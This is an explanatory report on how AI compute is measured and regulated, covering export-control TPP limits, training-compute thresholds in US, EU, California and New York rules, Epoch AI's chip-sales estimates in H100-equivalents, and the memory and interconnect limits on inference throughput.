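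Earlier rules had already set limits for groups of chips. The October 2022 rules, as quoted by KPMG, defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Multiplying either number by its bit length gives 6.4 million in TPP units, so BIS was already treating one 64-bit operation as worth two 32-bit ones. But the definition covers only those two formats. About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits, whereas about 400 have a total TPP of 6.4 million, because TPP uses the format with the highest product of speed and bit length.

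The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set TPP limits for whole countries. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists a cumulative allocation of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s or 5,600 Rubins. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The November rule took effect on November 19 and also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centers that already serve the affected customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS is taking comments until January 19. Voltgrid News' *Hassett on NVIDIA Chips for China* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said on November 29 that export policy "has to be tightened up" if NVIDIA's latest chips had reached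 China. He did not announce a new rule or a date for one.

### Thresholds for training runs

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting thresholds for both total operations and operations per second. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, and companies had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

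The order attached no number format to the cluster threshold and did not mention sparsity, so the number of H100s needed to reach it varies by a factor of four:

- 10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s at dense FP16
- 10²⁰ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 50,500 at dense FP8, or sparse FP16
- 10²⁰ ÷ (3,958 × 10¹²) ≈ 25,300 at sparse FP8

BIS addressed part of the problem in September 2024, when it proposed detailed reporting rules that excluded sparsity from the maximum. The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold still varied by a factor of two, depending on the number format. Under the same wording, the number of Rubin chips would have varied by a factor of almost nine, from 25,000 at FP16 to 2,900 at FP4. If BIS had written the threshold in TPP, as it did for individual chips, there would have been a single count for the H100.

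| Measure | Training threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, closed model weights | 10²⁶ operations | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Has applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Has applied since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Signed December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |

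Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a license requirement for exporting the weights of closed models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings duties to test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information, with heavier duties for companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. New York's legislature had also proposed a minimum training cost of $100 million, but the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated brought the state's act closer to California's.

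All of these thresholds count each operation once, whatever its number format, so they treat low-precision arithmetic differently from TPP. The American wording includes both integer and floating-point operations, but the EU definition covers only floating-point ones, so read literally it would miss a model trained with integer arithmetic.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let providers estimate total training compute either by counting operations or from the hardware. The estimate should be within 30% of the true value, in the provider's best judgment. This is much stricter than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its "Confident" label, but developers have the advantage of knowing their own token counts and utilization. They must also estimate the total before a large run begins, which requires predicting utilization.

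Based on the H100's dense BF16 peak, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 39 days at 30% utilization, 29 days at 40%, or 23 days at 50%. Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP takes ten times as long, or 293 days at 40%. The same number of Rubin chips would reach it in 72 days, also at 40% utilization and in 16-bit arithmetic.

For many models, errors of this size do not change the legal result. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American one, and doubling the estimate by using the sparse peak would not change that. DeepSeek-V3 is below the EU threshold whether the FP8 calculation is right or wrong. But an outsider who assumed 50% utilization for Reflection's Beam would get 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model exceeded the EU threshold.

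### Is training compute a good basis for regulation?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using compute thresholds in regulation. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and developers can estimate how much they will use before training, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can verify the amount to some extent, and a developer who cuts compute to avoid a threshold usually gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, and then to rely on evaluations of those models.

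Sara Hooker objects in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed less than a year later. The 6-FLOP rule puts Falcon's training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama's at 7 × 10²³, roughly a fifth as much. Supporters of thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to identify the leading models of its own time, and that regulators can adjust it. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate models below it. In California, the state's technology department recommends updates each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. This reply is reasonable for frontier models, but it does little about a small, efficient model that matches the dangerous abilities of a model from two years before.

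Hooker also points out that developers can improve a model's results after training, for instance by running it longer on each answer. The training total excludes that computation. Heim and Koessler accept this limitation and propose combining the threshold with tests of the finished system. California counts reinforcement learning, which captures some of the computation used to teach a model to reason at length, but not the computation later used to answer users.

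Her third complaint is that nobody had settled what to count, for example when one model generates the training data for another. The EU guidelines have since settled much of this, and they count compute used for synthetic data. The remaining uncertainty mainly affects outsiders, like the one estimating Beam, who have to guess at utilization and number format. A developer can usually tell from its own training logs whether its total is above 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the total is very close.

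## Counting the world's AI chips and measuring inference, 2023 to 2026

Export rules set limits for single chips and data centers, but estimating the AI compute of a country or the whole world requires adding up dozens of kinds of chips from competing makers. Epoch AI does this by looking up each chip's peak FLOP/s, converting it to a common unit and multiplying by estimated sales. The total is usable, but it is a poor guide to how much text the chips can generate. In November 2026 Epoch published a separate index for inference, which has become a main use of AI chips.

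### Epoch's hardware database

Epoch AI keeps a dataset of more than 180 accelerators, chips for training and running machine-learning models. The dataset began with chips that developers had used to train notable models, and Epoch AI then added others that manufacturers clearly designed for the purpose. It excludes CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The ratings come from datasheets, and many entries are blank because few chips support every number format.

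Epoch AI has a column called "ML OP/s" for ranking chips without choosing a format each time. It lists each chip's highest rate in any format of 8 bits or more. The column uses "OP" instead of "FLOP" because the fastest format may use integers. The A100 is listed at 624 trillion operations per second, its dense rate for 8-bit integers. The V100's highest qualifying rate is 125 trillion at FP16, so the A100 looks five times as fast in this column, although it is only 2.5 times as fast at 16 bits. The column excludes 4-bit rates, so Blackwell Ultra's qualifying rate is 5,000 TFLOP/s, not its 4-bit rate of 15,000.

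In 2023, Epoch studied 47 chips and found that, at a fixed number format, peak FLOP/s doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every four. Growth now looks faster. Epoch found that the peak FLOP/s of hardware used in leading training runs rose 1.41-fold a year, doubling about every two years, though partly through smaller formats. Between the V100 in 2017 and Rubin in 2026, the dense FP16 peak of NVIDIA's top chip doubled about every 1.8 years and its memory bandwidth about every two. This comparison covers only one company's best products, and the newer ones combine two large pieces of silicon (dies) in one package. Still, memory bandwidth on these chips has grown almost as fast as 16-bit peak FLOP/s, though not as fast as the headline ratings.

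### From chip ratings to a world total

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Epoch AI collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and calculated each one's performance by adding up the peak 16-bit FLOP/s of its chips. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. Each dollar of hardware therefore bought about 25% more peak FLOP/s every year.

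Epoch's sales data use 8-bit rates instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × chip's dense 8-bit peak ÷ H100's dense 8-bit peak

Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch chose 8 bits because it understands that major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. The H100 was a natural reference because it was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

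The number of chips is harder to establish than the rating. NVIDIA reports revenue each quarter but seldom says how many chips of each kind it sold, so Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip types and divides each share by an estimated price. These estimates could be checked in late 2025, when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. Huang was counting dies, and each Blackwell GPU has two, so his Blackwell figure means 3 million GPUs. Epoch's model had 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is fairly close. Multiplying Huang's 6 million by the rating for a whole GPU would overstate the total by about 7.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

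Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Its estimates are most certain for NVIDIA and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips. For Huawei, the chip's rating is also uncertain. Epoch estimates 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips for one quarter of 2024 and converts them to about 35,000 H100e, with an interval from 27,000 to 46,000. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, and it counts chips on delivery, which may be some time before a data center switches them on.

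Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the power for servers and buildings. In May, Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave a total of around 20 million and estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025.

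In July, Epoch was tracking more than 60 very large data centers with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That implies a world total of about 44 million H100e, more than twice the May figure of 20 million. One explanation is that the May figure covered sales only through the end of 2025. If so, growth of 2.6 to 3.3 times a year would bring it to between 35 and 40 million by the end of July. The 12 million also seems to include sites still under construction, which would make 44 million an overestimate.

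### Two growth rates

Epoch reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also reports that quarterly additions, the compute in the chips sold each quarter, have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that additions grew faster in 2023, at a pace of roughly 6-fold. They also mention signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

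The total's growth rate responds slowly to a change in sales growth. Suppose chip makers sell 1 unit of compute in the first year and 6 in the second, and then increase sales 2.5-fold a year, to 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth. The total in use goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5, so it grows 7-fold, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth will approach that rate. Epoch's latest one-year figure for the total, 2.6-fold, fits this pattern.

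Both rates measure compute, which can grow much faster than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its work on the subject, the chip designer Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The number shipped rose 65% from the previous quarter, but their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer TPUs are faster.

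### How the number format changes the total

The table shows how many H100s each chip is worth at different number formats. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the 4-bit column divides each chip's 4-bit rate by the H100's 8-bit rate. The last column uses TPP, the measure in US export rules.

| GPU | 16 bits | 8 bits (Epoch's H100e) | 4 bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
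| Blackwell Ultra | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 8.8 |

A million Blackwell Ultra chips are therefore equivalent to 2.5 million H100s or 7.6 million, depending on whether they run 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. These values are for the GB300, the version NVIDIA sells in racks of 72. The standalone B300 is rated about 10% lower. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists it at 13,500 dense FP4 TFLOP/s, compared with 15,000 for the GB300.

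Epoch says the choice of number format usually does not matter, because peak rates tend to double when the number of bits halves. Rubin chips depart from that pattern between 16 and 8 bits, so as they enter service, a world total in 8-bit operations will rise much faster than one in 16-bit operations. Analysts will therefore need care when joining the supercomputer series to the sales series.

### Why generating text uses so little of the peak

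An H100 can do 989 trillion dense FP16 operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. Keeping its tensor cores fully used therefore takes 989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 FLOP for every byte it reads.

Generating text for one user can use only a small fraction of the chip's peak FLOP/s. A language model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the active weights from memory for each token. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes and requires 2 FLOP per token, or 1 FLOP per byte. The chip needs 295 FLOP per byte to reach its peak, so it can reach at most 1/295 of it, about 0.3%.

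A dense model with 30 billion weights, for example, occupies 60 GB at 16 bits. An H100 takes 18 milliseconds to read that much, so it can generate at most 56 tokens per second. At 60 billion FLOP per token, this is 3.35 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s. Storing the weights in 8 bits would double the speed, but the 8-bit peak is also twice as high, so the chip would still reach only 0.3% of its peak.

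When a chip generates text for a single user, memory bandwidth is a much better guide to its speed than peak FLOP/s. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but its memory is faster than the H100's and would let it write up to 67 tokens per second with the same model. Epoch's data show sales of about 960,000 H20s in 2024, which count as 144,000 H100e. With each chip serving one user, they could have matched about 1.15 million H100s.

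A chip can run much closer to its peak during prefill, the stage when the model processes the prompt, than during text generation. The model has all the prompt's tokens from the start and can process many of them together, so the chip uses each weight many times after reading it once.

### Batching, long contexts and links between chips

Operators rarely give a whole chip to one user. They batch requests, so the chip reads each weight once and applies it to the next token of every conversation in the batch. With 100 users, each byte of 16-bit weights is used for 100 FLOP. At about 295 users, the multiplications by the weights would need the H100's full peak FP16 speed.

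Larger batches mean slower service for each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results for Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack system with 72 Rubin GPUs, from the industry benchmark MLPerf:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each user | Wait for first token (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
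| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

Total output rose 61-fold between the two tests, though both used the same type of system with the same peak FLOP/s. An operator who has promised quick replies cannot use most of that increase.

Long conversations limit batching in another way. A model stores intermediate results for earlier text in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process that text again for every new token. Each user needs a separate cache, which the chip has to read along with the weights. Suppose the 30-billion-weight model needs 0.1 MB of cache per token and each user's conversation is 100,000 tokens long, so each cache takes up 10 GB. The next table gives the maximum output at 16 bits if memory is the only constraint.

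| GPU | H100e | Memory (GB) | Users that fit | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 | 2 | 84 |
| H200 | 1 | 141 | 8 | 274 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 268 | 20 | 615 |

The H200 has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100 but produces more than three times as many tokens here, because its memory is larger and faster. The B300 produces about seven times as many as the H100. All three are using only a tiny part of their arithmetic capacity.

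Links between chips matter most for mixture-of-experts models. If a model sends each token to one in 32 of its sub-networks, or experts, a batch of 295 requests gives each expert only about nine tokens, so keeping the tensor cores busy takes about 9,400 requests. That is 1,180 requests per GPU on an eight-GPU server, but 131 on a 72-GPU rack with the experts spread across all the GPUs. Spreading the experts this way requires the GPUs to exchange data at every layer, so the links have to be fast. A summary of SemiAnalysis's tests, posted on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, describes the same advantage for 72-GPU racks. The advantage shrinks when each user wants very fast output, because the batches become so small that the work stays within eight GPUs.

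### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

On November 9, 2026, Epoch published an index intended to capture these effects. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) compares chips by their memory and communication between chips as well as their FLOP/s. The index models how much inference a chip could do on specified workloads and reports the result in GB300-equivalents.

Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agentic workloads in Epoch's model, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. In agentic work, a model carries out a long task in many steps, often using tools such as a code editor, so its context keeps growing. Nexithon also reports that a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server. The two chips use the same silicon and their peak ratings differ by about 10%, so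 most of that gap comes from the links between GPUs.

A 25-fold gain is plausible. In the long-conversation example, the B300 had a 7-fold advantage over the H100 from memory alone, and multiplying by 1.9 for the rack would make it about 14-fold. Storing weights in 4 bits could add more. Measured gains are also far above 2.5-fold, though they vary widely. According to the SemiWiki summary, Blackwell racks have up to about 100 times the throughput of H100s running FP8 when users require fast output. The gain in tokens per dollar over the Hopper generation ranged from 9.7-fold to 65-fold, depending on the required speed. These tests used very large mixture-of-experts models, which suit a 72-GPU rack particularly well.

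The choice of workload has a large effect on any such index. Short conversations, or overnight jobs in huge batches, would probably show a smaller gap between the GB300 and the H100. But Epoch had good reason to concentrate on agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX*, a SemiAnalysis article introducing a benchmark for coding agents, that long agentic workloads now dominate production inference traffic. In their benchmark, more than 95% of the context a model needs is already cached, so the chip can skip most of the prefill, the part of inference that makes the best use of peak FLOP/s.

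Epoch then applied the index to its sales data, and Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e of hardware therefore became about 1.8 times as good at running agents. This improvement presumably came from Blackwell chips' growing share of the total, so it should slow once they dominate, unless Rubin brings another large gain in memory and links between chips.

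The difference between 2.6 and 4.6 matters for predicting shortages. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimated trends in global inference capacity and found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Using growth in peak FLOP/s to represent supply would make such a gap look larger than it is.

### Why Epoch still counts in FLOP/s

Epoch calls operations per second "the single most useful metric" for its sales totals, but acknowledges that real performance can differ from the specifications. Anyone can repeat the conversion to H100e with a datasheet and a calculator. The same calculation works for NVIDIA, Google and Amazon chips, even those nobody has tested on a common inference benchmark.

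Peak FLOP/s also stays the same when the software changes, whereas inference output can increase sharply. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius on a server with eight B300 GPUs. With only the GPUs' own memory for caches, 60% of the prefill work was recomputing context the system had already processed. Adding shared storage for the caches raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. If Epoch measured the world's hardware by token output, changes like this would raise the total without anyone buying another AI chip. The total would also depend on which model Epoch assumed.

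Another reason to keep the unit is that owners can switch many chips between training and inference, and they seldom disclose the split. Large training runs process many tokens at once and commonly reach 20% to 40% of peak, so H100e is a reasonable measure of how much training a group of chips could do.

But these advantages do not make H100e suitable for estimating how many agents the world's chips could run. Its errors do not average out, because it consistently underrates chips with large, fast memory, such as those in NVIDIA's newer racks. It could also undervalue hardware designed for very fast replies, because it does not count that speed even when buyers pay extra for it. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, OpenAI and other leading labs are evaluating specialized systems from Cerebras and Groq that give up some batch throughput for faster replies.
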